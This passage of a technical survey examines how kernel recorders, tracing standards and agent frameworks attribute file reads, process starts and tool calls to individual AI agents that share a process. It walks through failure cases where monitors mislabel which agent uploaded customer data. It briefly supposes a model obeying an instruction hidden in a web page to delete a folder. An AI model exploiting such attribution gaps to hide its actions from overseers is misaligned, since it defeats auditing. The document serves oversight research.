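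Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with a program that repeated typical agent actions, such as starting a process or renaming a file, 1,000 times. On average over 90 rounds, Agent-Warden added 0.2–3.5% to completion times and 0.6–3.7% to the processor time spent in the kernel. The 0.2% increase is hard to distinguish from zero because it varied by 1.2 percentage points between rounds.

ExecWeave's portable recorder slowed tasks down far more. The median increase in running time was 408.8% for a very short task, 85.2% for a medium one and 62.3% for the longest, which took about four seconds without the recorder. These tasks started many processes and wrote many files, so an agent that mostly waits for model replies might slow down less.

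### Two agents on one thread

No published test of the four systems covers two agents known to share a thread, so what follows is an inference from the systems' designs. In the single-threaded run of process 4100, both agents read their files and query their models before either reply arrives, and B's reply arrives first.

Suppose that the replies arrive more than 500 milliseconds apart, and that ExecWeave learns from the framework that A requested the command. The table shows where each system would place the four events:

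| Event | Actual agent | AgentSight | ExecWeave | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `customers.csv` | A | no link | process 4100 | no label | some agent |
| Read `notes.md` | B | no link | process 4100 | **A** | some agent |
| Write `summary.txt` | B | B | process 4100 | B | some agent |
| Start process 4177 | A | A | A | **B** | some agent |

AgentSight can't place the two reads because they happen before any reply arrives. This example is harder than usual for AgentSight because the file names come from the program rather than from the model's reply. If the model's reply had included a tool call to read `customers.csv`, AgentSight could have matched the read by text. AgentSight can match the write only by time, but it can match the start of process 4177 by both time and text, because A's reply appears as an argument.

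ExecWeave links only the process start to an agent, because the other three events happen inside process 4100 and involve no separate command. It could link the start to the wrong agent if both agents ran `upload`. For example, A might request the command first, and B might request it before A's process starts. B's request closes A's window, so A's process falls into B's window. If the recorder misses B's process, or that process never starts, A's process is the only one that fits, and ExecWeave links it to B.

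AgentLoupe's errors come from attaching labels to the thread. If it treats both model requests as new prompts, the run goes like this:

1. A reads `customers.csv` while the thread has no label.
2. A sends its request, and the thread gets label 1.
3. B reads `notes.md` on the same thread, so the read goes under label 1.
4. B sends its request, and the thread switches to label 2.
5. B's reply arrives, and B writes `summary.txt` under label 2, which is correct.
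6. A's reply arrives on the connection with label 1. AgentLoupe won't replace a newer label with an older one, so the thread keeps label 2, and process 4177 inherits it.

The log would then record the upload of customer data under B's label. If AgentLoupe did restore label 1 when A's reply arrived, the upload would be labeled correctly, but the read of `notes.md` would still be mislabeled. Links between the labels might alert an analyst, but they wouldn't show which events were mislabeled.

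If each agent did all its work on its own thread, AgentLoupe would probably attribute everything after the first prompt correctly. A thread pool would reintroduce errors, because a pool thread can keep the label from an earlier job when it starts work for another agent. Agent-Warden avoids these errors because it uses a single marker per process, which can't identify individual agents.

The label rules can also fail at a shared tool server, even when the agents have separate processes. Suppose agents A and B both send requests to a server on the same machine before it carries out either one. Under the rules, the server receives A's label first and B's newer label replaces it, so the server does A's work under B's label. If AgentLoupe rejects B's label because it comes from another session, the server does B's work under A's label instead. Agent-Warden wouldn't mark the server for these requests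 because it doesn't follow sockets.

Model traffic contains more evidence than AgentSight's published method uses. A request normally includes the conversation so far, so an observer could group requests that continue the same history and treat each group as one agent. The observer could also match requests to files. In this run, the text of `customers.csv` appears in A's request, which would link A to the read that AgentSight leaves unassigned. Messages between agents could be found the same way, because a message to B has to appear in B's next model request before it can influence B's model. In principle, this could reveal delegation that never causes a kernel event.

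This approach may not distinguish two copies of one conversation, because they share a history. If a program summarises old messages, one request no longer matches the next. An agent may also read a file and send its model only a number calculated from it, so the file's text never appears in the request. No test of grouping requests this way is reported for any of the four systems.

### Following tasks inside a thread

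Engineers who trace requests through web services have faced the same problem for longer, because each service may handle many requests at once. *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reconstructs the path of a request without changing the services. DeepFlow uses eBPF to record messages as they enter and leave each process.

DeepFlow matches messages between services by the sequence numbers that network connections already use. Inside a service, it links them mainly by thread. If a thread receives a request on one socket and then sends a request on another, DeepFlow treats the first as the cause of the second. This works if a thread finishes its computation for one request before turning to the next, and pauses only for network communication.

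DeepFlow assumes that a thread processes one message at a time, which isn't true of an event loop that runs several agents. Suppose a model's reply to agent B arrives on one socket, and the thread next sends a request for agent A on another. DeepFlow's rule would probably connect the two, although they belong to different agents. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the same assumption prevents DeepFlow from handling message queues. To follow work that moves between threads, DeepFlow depends on identifiers that some programs, such as the web server Nginx, can add to their messages.

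DeepFlow has a partial solution for programs written in Go. These divide their work into coroutines, which are tasks that take turns on a smaller number of threads, much as asyncio tasks do in Python. DeepFlow records which coroutine creates which as the program runs, then treats each family of coroutines as if it were a thread. An agent that ran in its own family of coroutines would therefore keep its own identity, even on a shared thread.

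OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for tracing, has a similar tool that also covers Python. According to *Trace context association in OBI*, the tool observes which asyncio task is running and which tasks it creates. It also follows work that a task hands to another thread through one of asyncio's standard functions. A newer page, *Distributed traces with OBI*, lists support for versions 3.9 to 3.14 of the standard Python interpreter, with either the default event loop or a faster replacement called uvloop.

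The asyncio task number is the missing information for process 4100, where each agent has its own task. The OpenTelemetry tool uses this number to connect incoming and outgoing web requests, but a recorder could also attach it to file reads and process starts. All four events would then fall into the right two groups, including the reads that AgentSight can't place. The task numbers wouldn't identify which group was A's, although the model requests sent from each task probably would. None of the four agent recorders is described as tracking asyncio tasks.

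Research on request tracing is also ahead in measuring errors. *CrossTrace* (Phan, 2025) reports over 90% accuracy in connecting the records of individual operations across threads and services. That figure comes from web services, so it doesn't show how well any method would work on agents, but it shows that researchers can measure this kind of accuracy.

Task tracking would work less well with AutoGen than with the simple program in process 4100. AutoGen's runtime creates a new task for each message in its queue, so an agent that handles 20 messages has 20 tasks. The runtime creates them all, so their common origin doesn't identify the agent. OpenTelemetry lists work that passes through a framework's queue as a case where its tool can lose the connection. An observer might still link the 20 tasks by matching the conversation history in their model requests, but this wouldn't work for a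 task that made no model call.

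## What would the application have to record?

An outside observer has to infer which agent caused an event, but the application already has this information. The framework creates each agent, delivers its messages and carries out its tool calls, so it could log each of these actions as it happens.

To find the smallest useful annotation, take one candidate field at a time and apply the swap argument. The field is necessary if, without it, two runs with different lineage would leave the same record, even when the kernel log is complete and the application logs everything else on the list. Seven items pass this test:

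| Annotation | What to log | Lineage fact it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance identifier | A value unique to one running agent | Which records belong to the same agent |
| Creation | The creating agent, and whether the agent is new, copied or resumed | Who delegated to whom, and what a copied agent inherited |
| Ownership of work | The agent behind each stretch of work or operation | Who acted |
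| Messages and shared memory | Sender and recipient, or writer and reader, with times | What could have influenced what, between agents |
| Tool call | The call's ID and time, and the child process or server request that carried it out | Who started what |
| Remote identifier | The provider's request ID and any container ID | What could have influenced what, through a provider |
| Resumption | The agent's earlier process and the saved state it resumed from | Which records belong to the same agent, across processes |

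None of these items includes text that an agent read or wrote, so an organisation that can't keep copies of its customers' conversations could still log all seven.

### Telling agents apart

Labeling each event with a unique instance identifier distinguishes workers that share a name. Suppose process 4100 hosts two workers named `researcher`. In one run, the first worker reads `customers.csv` and the second starts an upload program. In another run, the first worker does both and the second does nothing. If the application labels events only by name, both records contain a read by `researcher` and a process start by `researcher`. But if the workers exchange nothing, the customer data could have reached the upload only in the second run.

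The identifier doesn't show where an agent's history came from. Suppose A reads `payroll.csv`, and the program then creates B, which writes a report. B could start with an empty history or with a copy of A's conversation. Neither way of creating B causes a kernel event, but the payroll file could have influenced the report only if B started with the copy. The application should therefore log the source of any copied history. It should also log the last message copied, because a program can branch from an earlier point in A's conversation, and B would not inherit anything A read after that point.

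### Work and messages inside one process

The application would have to record which agent each event belongs to, because the kernel record stays the same when A and B exchange the files they read, as in the original swap. It could write one entry at each switch between agents instead of labeling every event. As with MPI's task variable, each entry would apply to all events until the next switch.

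Recording ownership makes it more important to record messages. The undivided graph of process 4100 already contains any dependency that a message between A and B could create, but a divided graph may not. In the earlier run, A sends B the number of customers for `summary.txt`. If the application records ownership but not messages, the graph is the same as for a run without that message, and it wrongly has no path from the customer file to the summary. An application that can't log the messages between two agents should therefore keep both agents in one unit, which adds false dependencies but preserves the real ones.

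If several agents share memory, such as a notebook, the application also has to log each read and write, because an agent that read the notebook before a change can't have learned about the change from that read.

### Links to other processes and services

A single agent can make tool calls that are hard to tell apart. Suppose agent A asks for the script `sync.py` to run in the background, then reads a web page, then asks for the same script again. The first call waits in a queue, so both child processes start after the page has arrived. One of them, process 4177, deletes a folder. The page could have influenced the request behind process 4177 only if that request was the second call. The kernel events and the agent are the same in either case, so the application must record the ID and time of the tool call behind each process.

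For a shared tool server, the tool-call ID can also identify the agent. When agents A and B both use process 5200, the kernel record is the same whether A requested the read and B the write or the other way round. If the server logs a tool-call ID with each operation, and the application logs which agent made each call, matching the IDs shows which agent requested each operation.

Remote identifiers matter when agents can share data through a provider's machine. Suppose agent A sends `customers.csv` to a provider, where a script saves a table in container C. Agent B later has the provider run another script and writes the result to `summary.txt`. B's request may reuse container C or run in a new container. The local kernel log has the same connections to the same address in both cases, but the customer data could have reached the summary only if B's request reused C. Recording the container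 ID would distinguish the two cases. The request ID can help match a local event to the provider's records, if the provider shares them.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, point out that an agent's identity can persist while its process restarts or moves, and they propose a lifecycle manager that gives each agent a durable identifier. An investigator could use this identifier to join the agent's two processes without any further link, but it wouldn't show which saved state the agent resumed from. Suppose process 6100 saves the agent's progress, reads `payroll.csv`, saves again and exits. Process 8200 then resumes the agent, from the first save in one run and from the second in another. Only in the second run could the agent have carried the payroll data into process 8200. The resumption record should therefore identify the saved state as well as the earlier process's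 machine, PID and start time. If a framework assigns a new identifier at every start, investigators would also need this record to join the two processes.

Many applications need to record only part of the list. A program that runs one agent in one process, with no hosted tools and no way to resume, has nothing to log for messages, containers or earlier processes.

### The annotated record of process 4100

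In the original example, A's upload program runs as process 4177. Treat the start of that program as A's tool call `call-7`, and leave out the model traffic as before. The record then has seven rows:

| Time | Kernel event | Agent | Other annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| before t1 | none | A | new, created by the host program |
| before t1 | none | B | new, created by the host program |
| t1 | process 4100 reads `customers.csv` | A | |
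| t2 | process 4100 reads `notes.md` | B | |
| t3 | process 4100 writes `summary.txt` | B | |
| t4 | process 4100 starts process 4177 | A | `call-7` |
| t5 | process 4177 connects to the remote address | A | `call-7`, through the start at t4 |

An analyst can now replace the single node for process 4100 with one node for each agent:

```
customers.csv --t1--> 4100/A --t4--> process 4177 --t5--> remote address
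notes.md      --t2--> 4100/B --t3--> summary.txt
```

Both real paths remain, and both false ones have disappeared. `customers.csv` no longer connects to `summary.txt`, because the read is attached to A and the write to B. `notes.md` no longer connects to process 4177, because the read is attached to B and the start of the process to A.

This result depends on A and B having exchanged no messages, and a lack of message rows proves that only if the application logs every message. The application should therefore state whether it does. If A did send B the customer count between t1 and t3, a message row would restore the path from `customers.csv` to `summary.txt`, and the path would then reflect a real flow of information.

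### What existing vocabularies supply

W3C PROV is a general provenance standard from the web's main standards body. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) builds on its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. Standard relations such as `used`, `wasGeneratedBy` and `wasAssociatedWith` connect them. A developer could express all seven items in these terms. But PROV doesn't set the level of detail, so a record that treats process 4100 as one software agent is as valid as one that separates A from B.

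PROV expresses relations such as "depend on" and "trigger" only weakly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* gives them stronger meanings, but keeps PROV's meanings for using, generating and deriving data.

PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI agents, tool executions and model calls. A developer marks a tool's function in the source code, and the system logs the function's inputs and outputs and links them to the agent and to any model calls that informed the tool. Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow for a metal 3D printer, in which an agent chooses settings for each layer and its earlier choices inform later ones. Their example queries trace a bad choice back to the prompt and the sensor data. In this preliminary test, the live connection to the sensors was still under development, and the researchers didn't measure how often links were missing or wrong.

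PROV-AGENT's agent identifier is also poorly suited to identifying an agent instance. The system assigns it when an MCP server starts, so two conversations that use the same server would probably appear as one agent.

OpenTelemetry's records are called spans. A span describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times and usually the ID of the larger operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a field called `gen_ai.agent.id`. Its example value begins with `asst_`, the prefix for IDs from OpenAI's Assistants service. tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026) argues that this field typically identifies an assistant registered with a vendor, not one run of it. Two simultaneous runs of the same assistant would then share the ID.

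The field `gen_ai.conversation.id` comes closer to identifying an agent instance, but parent and child agents can share a conversation ID. A proposal from the web publishing project Drupal, *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, describes a thread tag shared by the calls of a parent agent and its sub-agent. If a developer copied this tag into the conversation field, the field would not distinguish the two agents.

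OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list has fields for the IDs of tool calls and model responses, but none for a parent agent, how an agent started, or the process that ran a tool call. The nesting of spans can often show which agent called which. The list may be out of date, because OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions still had no official release on August 21.

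Claude Code's spans are more specific. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the spans for each sub-agent's or teammate's model calls and tool calls have an `agent_id`, and a `parent_agent_id` identifies the agent that started that sub-agent or teammate. The main session has neither, so investigators have to identify it by its `session.id`. Agents that the main session starts directly have no `parent_agent_id`. An investigator therefore has to read a missing value as "the main session", although a value lost through a fault would look the same.

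The session ID mostly follows the agent's conversation. Clearing the conversation produces a new ID, and resuming a session without copying it keeps the old one. A separate metric records whether a session started fresh, resumed or continued, but has no category for a copied session. Anthropic also numbers events from zero in each process. If the numbers return to zero partway through a session, the agent has probably moved to a new process, but the numbering doesn't identify either process.

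*Agent libOS* comes closest to the full list. Its "processes" are agents managed by the runtime, not kernel processes. Each has an identifier, a list of children and a message queue that survives a restart. Starting a new agent and forking an existing one are separate operations, and an agent forked from a saved checkpoint gets a new identity. A tree of operations links model calls to tool calls and to their effects on outside services. Shared memory consists of versioned objects, so the record can show which version an agent received. However, the paper's formal description of an agent's state has no field for a kernel PID.

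The table compares all five. "General" means that a developer could express the item in PROV but has to decide how.

| Item | W3C PROV | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry | Claude Code's spans and metrics | *Agent libOS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance identifier | General | Partly: assigned when a server starts | Partly: agent and conversation IDs | Yes, using the session ID for the main agent | Yes |
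| Creator and manner of creation | General | General | Creator often, through nesting; manner no | Creator yes; manner only for sessions, with no value for copies | Yes |
| Ownership of work | General | Tool executions and model responses | Model and tool calls | Model and tool calls | Operations that go through the runtime |
| Messages and shared memory | General | Partly: data passed into and out of tools | No dedicated field | No dedicated field on model or tool spans | Yes |
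| Tool call behind a process or request | General | Tool execution, but no PID | Tool-call ID, but no PID | Tool-call ID, but no PID | Tool-call record, but no kernel PID |
| Request or container ID | General | Provider's name only | Response ID, but no container ID | Request ID, but no container ID | Request and response IDs |
| Link to the earlier process | General | No | Conversation ID at most | Same session ID, but no PID | Same agent ID, but no kernel PID |

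None of the last four has a dedicated field for the kernel process behind a tool call or for the earlier process of a resumed agent. Without these fields to connect the application's record to the kernel's, an investigator has to match the two by time or command line. The four also lack a dedicated field for the container ID, although providers return that ID to the application. In most cases ownership stops at the tool call, so if the framework itself reads a file while preparing an agent's next request, that read may have no recorded owner.

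Much of the rest is optional. OpenTelemetry requires the agent ID only "if applicable" and the conversation ID only "when available", and it recommends the response ID but doesn't require it. Anthropic's tracing is in beta and off by default. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent that can export spans for tool calls and hand-offs to sub-agents, but only if the user starts it with an extra option. An investigator can't count on finding these records after an incident unless someone turned on tracing beforehand.

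The missing data is small and consists mostly of identifiers that the application or the operating system already has. Passing it to other programs and linking it to kernel events is a separate problem.

### Possible influence is not cause

Even with all seven items, the record shows only what could have influenced an agent's action. Suppose an agent reads `notes.md` and a web page, sends both to its model in one request, and receives a tool call that deletes a folder. The model may have followed an instruction hidden in the page, or it may have made the same tool call after reading the notes alone. The kernel events and the annotation would be identical in both cases. If an agent reads 20 files before it acts, the record still leaves 20 possible sources for that action.

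Recording what each model call contained can shorten the list. For every call, Agent libOS logs which stored objects the request included and which it left out, for example because the request was too long. An object left out of a request can't have influenced that reply directly, although it may have shaped an earlier reply that is still in the conversation. The runtime treats every included object as a possible influence and keeps its labels, even when the object appears not to have affected the reply.

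The model's saved text may not show why it made a decision, because a model's explanation may not match what determined its choice. This limits one of Souza and colleagues' example queries, which retrieves the model's response to find the reasoning behind a decision. Hidden reasoning is often unavailable as well. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking even from its fullest logs, and Agent libOS doesn't record hidden reasoning.

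*From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes relations that record whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, based on a comparison of their content. These relations are useful for checking an agent's answer, but they don't establish that a document caused the model to make a claim, because the model might have made it without the document.

Better evidence would come from sending the same request many times, with and without the web page, and comparing how often the deletion appears in the model's output. That requires the full text of the request, which is not among the seven items. The comparison would measure only the page's average effect on the model's behaviour, so the page might still have made no difference in the recorded run.

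## How can the annotation be attached to kernel events and checked?

An application can log that agent A made tool call `call-7`, and the kernel can log that process 4100 started process 4177. Both entries may be correct, but an investigator can't join them reliably if neither contains an identifier from the other. Matching them by time or file name reintroduces the guesswork that the annotation should remove. In *Layering in Provenance Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues rejected joining by name because even systems that described the same kind of object had trouble agreeing on names, and an object in one layer may have no clear name in another.

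An application can link kernel events to agent instances by writing to the kernel's recorder, giving each child process an identifier when it starts, publishing the current agent's identifier in memory, or sending an identifier with each request.

### Writing to the kernel's recorder

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues built PASSv2, a modified Linux system that stores the history of files alongside the files. A program can add to that history, or "disclose" provenance, through six calls. The last column below suggests how an agent framework could use them:

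| Call | What it does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `pass_mkobj` | Creates an object that the kernel can't otherwise see, such as a browser session | Create a node for agent A |
| `pass_read` | Reads data and returns the exact version of the file | Record which version of `customers.csv` A read |
| `pass_write` | Writes data together with records of its origins | Write `summary.txt` with B as its source |
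| `pass_freeze` | Starts a new version of an object, which prevents loops in the graph | Separate A's work before and after a message |
| `pass_reviveobj` | Reopens an object created earlier | Resume an agent in a new process |
| `pass_sync` | Saves an object's records even if no stored file depends on it | Keep the record of an agent that wrote no file |

The PASSv2 researchers added `pass_reviveobj` after finding that Firefox restores old sessions when it restarts, much like an agent resuming in a new process. PASSv2 also gives each object a number that it never reuses, whereas an operating system can reuse a PID.

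By default, PASSv2 discards a disclosed object unless a stored file descends from it. In process 4100, agent B wrote `summary.txt`, so PASSv2 would keep B's record. Agent A only started an upload, so without `pass_sync`, PASSv2 could discard the record of the agent that sent out the customer data.

One of the researchers' own cases shows how disclosure removes false dependencies. A Python script that plotted results from about 400 experiments opened every data file to decide which ones to use. By itself, PASSv2 linked the plot to all the files. A Python wrapper by itself identified the documents the script had used, but not the files they came from. Using both, the researchers could trace the plot to the right files.

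However, PASSv2 still records the kernel's coarser edge from the process to the file it wrote, even when the program discloses more. For process 4100, the graph would therefore contain both the false path from `customers.csv` to `summary.txt` and the real path through agent B. An analyst would have to use the disclosed edges where they exist and the kernel's edges elsewhere. None of the six calls starts a process, so the framework would also need a separate record to link A to process 4177.

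Some programs take developers much more work to connect to PASSv2 than others. Kepler, which runs scientific workflows, was simple to connect because it already had an interface for recording provenance. Firefox was much harder because it handles page loads in one part of the code and writes files in another. Agent frameworks have a similar problem when a tool's library writes a file far from the code that handles the tool call. PASSv2 also slowed programs by 0.7% to 23.1% in five tests.

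PASSv2's main practical problem was maintaining its changes to the kernel. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) reports that the original PASS changed 87 kernel files and that its developers found it almost impossible to keep up with new Linux releases. The paper's replacement, CamFlow, changed nine files. It accepts disclosed provenance from a program about any object for which the program holds a descriptor, the number it uses to refer to an open file or socket.

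CamFlow also offers an easier method for programs that already write logs. The administrator redirects the log to a special path, and CamFlow adds each message to the graph as a node attached to the process that wrote it. For the Apache web server, this requires changing one line of the configuration.

CamFlow creates a new version of a process whenever information flows into it, and it attaches each message to the current version. If process 4100 wrote "now running agent A" or "now running agent B" whenever it switched agents, an analyst could divide its events by agent, as with MPI's annotations. This works if the process has one thread. With several threads, another agent's file read could fall between a message and the operation it describes, so each message would also have to identify its operation.

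Both systems need a specially built kernel, and neither can observe what a remote tool server does with a request.

### Labelling a child process when it starts

Every process has environment variables, which are named text values that it normally inherits from its parent. A tracing program can use one called `TRACEPARENT` to pass on its trace context. MCP.Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives a sample value in the same format:

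```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The four parts are a format version, a trace ID shared by a group of linked operations, the span ID of the operation that made the request or started the process, and a set of flags. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded the trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* sets out how programs should pass such values. It reached release-candidate status in July 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Claude Code already uses the variable, though what it passes on depends on the recipient, as Anthropic describes:

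| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's own process | `TRACEPARENT` and `TRACESTATE` from the calling application. Only Agent SDK runs and non-interactive sessions use them. |
| Bash and PowerShell commands | `TRACEPARENT`, with the span ID of the tool execution that started the command |
| Tool servers reached over HTTP | A `traceparent` header on each request |
| Tool servers that Claude Code launches | None of Claude Code's `OTEL_*` settings. Anthropic's description of `TRACEPARENT` covers shell commands, not these servers. |

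Interactive Claude Code sessions ignore an incoming `TRACEPARENT` because it may be left over from a container or an automated build. Claude Code sends out a `TRACEPARENT` only if the user has turned tracing on. If it connects to its model through a custom proxy, the user also has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

Claude Code's spans lack a link to the kernel process, but for shell commands the `TRACEPARENT` variable supplies one. A recorder that reads `TRACEPARENT` from process 4177 gets both the PID and the span ID. Linux Audit's standard fields include the command line but not the environment, so another recorder has to copy the variable when the program starts. This is feasible, since the first version of PASS captured environment variables.

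Child processes normally inherit the value, so programs that the command starts are also labeled. But this method can't label what process 4100 does itself, such as reading `customers.csv`. It also doesn't help with a program that is already running. If two agents send commands to one open shell, the shell keeps its original value unless something updates it for each command. A tool server that starts once and handles many calls has the same problem.

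A framework can also attach the wrong label by accident. Suppose agents A and B both run in process 4100. A stores its label in the process's environment, then pauses before starting a child process. B runs and overwrites A's label with its own. When A resumes and starts its child, the child inherits B's label. OpenTelemetry recommends giving each child its own copy of the environment, which avoids this.

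The trace ID and span ID in `TRACEPARENT` don't identify an agent. Claude Code starts a new top-level span for each user prompt, so one agent can have many trace IDs. Sub-agents' spans appear inside their parent's trace, so several agents can share a trace ID. To identify the agent, an investigator has to look up the span ID in the application's records, and the lookup fails if those records never arrived. Anthropic notes that by default Claude Code keeps running without reporting an error when it can't export its telemetry.

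### Publishing the current agent in memory

The kernel can inspect the memory of a running process. If the application keeps the current agent's identifier at a known place in its memory, an eBPF program can read it whenever the process opens a file or starts a child process. The application then doesn't have to change each file operation.

OpenTelemetry has two proposals for publishing information this way. The process-context proposal covers facts about the whole process. scottgerring (2026) describes a Rust implementation that publishes them in a memory region named `OTEL_CTX`, on Linux only. The values would be the same for every agent in process 4100.

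The thread-context proposal is more useful here. In *OTEP*, an OpenTelemetry enhancement proposal, scottgerring (2026) suggested storing the current trace ID, span ID and any custom attributes in a thread-local variable. An agent instance identifier could be one of those attributes, and would be worth including because a span ID alone cannot identify the agent instance if the tracing software never saved the span.

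The process-context proposal had been accepted by April 2026, and the thread-context proposal was added to the specification in July. According to Datadog, the developers were then only beginning to look at adding support to OpenTelemetry's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that applications use to produce traces. Support will be optional because some language runtimes can't easily signal when they switch between tasks.

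That signal is essential for agents on an event loop. Suppose each agent publishes its identifier once, as its first action, with `publish` standing for a function that updates the thread's value:

```python
async def agent_a():
    publish("A")
    data = open("customers.csv").read()
    reply = await ask_model(data)
    await asyncio.create_subprocess_exec("upload", reply)

async def agent_b():
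    publish("B")
    text = open("notes.md").read()
    reply = await ask_model(text)
    open("summary.txt", "w").write(reply)
```

As in the earlier run, A starts first, both agents wait for their models, and B's reply arrives before A's. A kernel-side reader would find these values:

| Event | Actual agent | Value if published once | Value if updated at every switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `customers.csv` | A | A | A |
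| Read `notes.md` | B | B | B |
| Write `summary.txt` | B | B | B |
| Start process 4177 | A | **B** | A |

B's value is still in place when A resumes, so the upload of customer data gets B's label. Adding `publish("A")` after A's first `await` would correct that event. But `ask_model` also pauses and resumes while it exchanges data with the provider, so its network operations could still get the wrong label. The update therefore belongs in the event loop:

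```
for each task that is ready:
    publish(the task's agent)
    run the task until it pauses or finishes
    publish(nothing)
```

The last step clears the value, as with MPI's task variable. A thread pool needs the same steps around each job. Python already keeps separate context variables for each asyncio task, but that isn't enough because the kernel-side reader takes the value from the thread's memory, not from those variables.

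Security tools may be able to use the same data. *Implementation of Otel 4947 thread context*, a draft change by Gui774ume, proposed a reader for an eBPF security module. The application registers the variable's location, and the module uses the kernel's record of the running thread to find the variable. Go programs need a different reader because OpenTelemetry takes their context from labels that Go's profiler uses.

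*Task local data* (Hung, 2025) describes another way to share thread-specific data with eBPF programs. Its main example is giving hints to the Linux scheduler, but a framework could presumably also use it to share an agent identifier.

### Sending an identifier with each request

An identifier in local memory doesn't reach a tool server on another machine, so the client has to include one in its request. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for this purpose. They go in `_meta`, the part of a request reserved for metadata. Names in `_meta` normally have a prefix based on a web domain, but these three are exempt because existing software already used them without one. If some programs had added a prefix, their records would no longer have matched those from programs that used the plain names.

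The `baggage` field holds named values that travel with the trace, so a client could use it to send the agent instance identifier itself. A service that receives it might pass it on to others, so the identifier shouldn't contain anything private.

The convention specifies the fields' names and formats but doesn't require anyone to send or log them. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the documentation for its Ruby SDK, says that the SDK passes the fields through unchanged and that connecting them to a tracing system is left to the server's developer. Kludex (2026) proposed that the Python SDK add trace context to requests automatically but record spans only if the user had configured tracing. Strands Agents, the documentation for an agent framework, says that the 2.x versions of MCP's Python package pass trace context without extra code.

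Claude Code's documentation describes putting the value in an HTTP header, whereas the MCP convention puts it in `_meta` in the request body. A server that reads only `_meta` could therefore miss a value that Claude Code sent.

The request ID that Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses to match a reply to its request is a poor substitute for trace context. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, MCP requires the client to resend the request with a new ID. One tool call could then cause two database writes under different request IDs.

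The server also has to connect the identifier to its own kernel events, either by logging it with each operation or by using one of the methods for labelling work inside a process.

An application may need several of these methods, because each covers different events:

| Method | Reads and writes inside process 4100 | Start of process 4177 | Work at a remote tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the kernel's recorder | Yes, where the framework records them | With a separate record | No |
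| Environment variable | No | Yes | No |
| Identifier published in memory | Yes, if updated at every switch | Yes | No |
| Identifier in the request | No | No | Yes, if the server logs it |

### Following one tool call

Suppose process 4100 follows Claude Code's conventions and has tracing turned on. Agent A makes tool call `call-7`, which starts `upload`, a program that supports tracing, as process 4177. The remote address belongs to an MCP tool server that stores reports and runs as process 7300 on another machine.

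**1. The application records the tool call.** It creates a span for the call and, inside it, another for the execution:

```
tool span:       agent_id = A, tool_use_id = call-7
execution span:  trace ID = 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736
                 span ID  = 00f067aa0ba902b7
```

**2. The application starts the child process.** It puts the execution span's context in the child's environment:

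```
TRACEPARENT=00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The kernel records that process 4100 started process 4177. A recorder that copies the variable can match PID 4177 to the execution span, then use the enclosing tool span to trace it to `call-7` and agent A.

**3. The child contacts the tool server.** `upload` reads the variable, creates its own span with the ID `b7ad6b7169203331`, and sends this request:

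```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "store_report",
    "arguments": {"text": "..."},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The trace ID is the same as before. The span ID has changed because the request came from `upload`, not directly from the application.

**4. The server does the work.** Process 7300 writes to `reports.db` and logs the `traceparent` value with the write.

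An investigator can then work backwards from the database without having to match times or command lines. The value in the server's log leads to `upload`'s span. That span's parent is the execution span, which leads to `call-7` and agent A.

The chain is easy to break. Claude Code gives shell commands `TRACEPARENT` but not its `OTEL_*` settings, which include the address where programs should send their spans. If `upload` has no settings of its own, its span may never reach the investigator, and the server's log would then refer to a span that appears nowhere else. The trace ID would still connect the write to the right trace, but if A had started sub-agents, that trace would include their work too.

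If `upload` doesn't support tracing, its request probably contains no trace context. The investigator could still show that A's child process connected to the server, but would have to find another way to match the connection to the database write.

### What the kernel can confirm

An application's log is a set of claims about what its agents did. Wong and Chen keep such reports separate from what the machine observed, since a logged command doesn't prove that the process ran. The kernel record can test part of each claim:

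| Claim in the application's log | What the kernel can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A read `customers.csv` at t1 | Process 4100 read the file at t1 | That A asked for the read |
| A's `call-7` started process 4177 | Process 4177 existed and descended from process 4100 | That the start belonged to `call-7` or to A |
| B wrote `summary.txt` at t3 | Process 4100 wrote the file at t3 | That B asked for the write |
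| A and B exchanged no messages | No recorded file or socket carried data between them | That they passed nothing through memory |

Comparing the application's log with the kernel record can expose some errors. If the application logs a file read that a complete kernel record lacks, either the read never happened or the application logged the wrong process or time. If the kernel records a file operation by process 4100 that the application's log doesn't assign to any agent, the annotation has a gap. An investigator can count these gaps without knowing which agent was responsible for any of the operations.

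But the checks can't detect whether the application has swapped the labels of A and B on every event, because all the processes, files and times would still match the kernel record.

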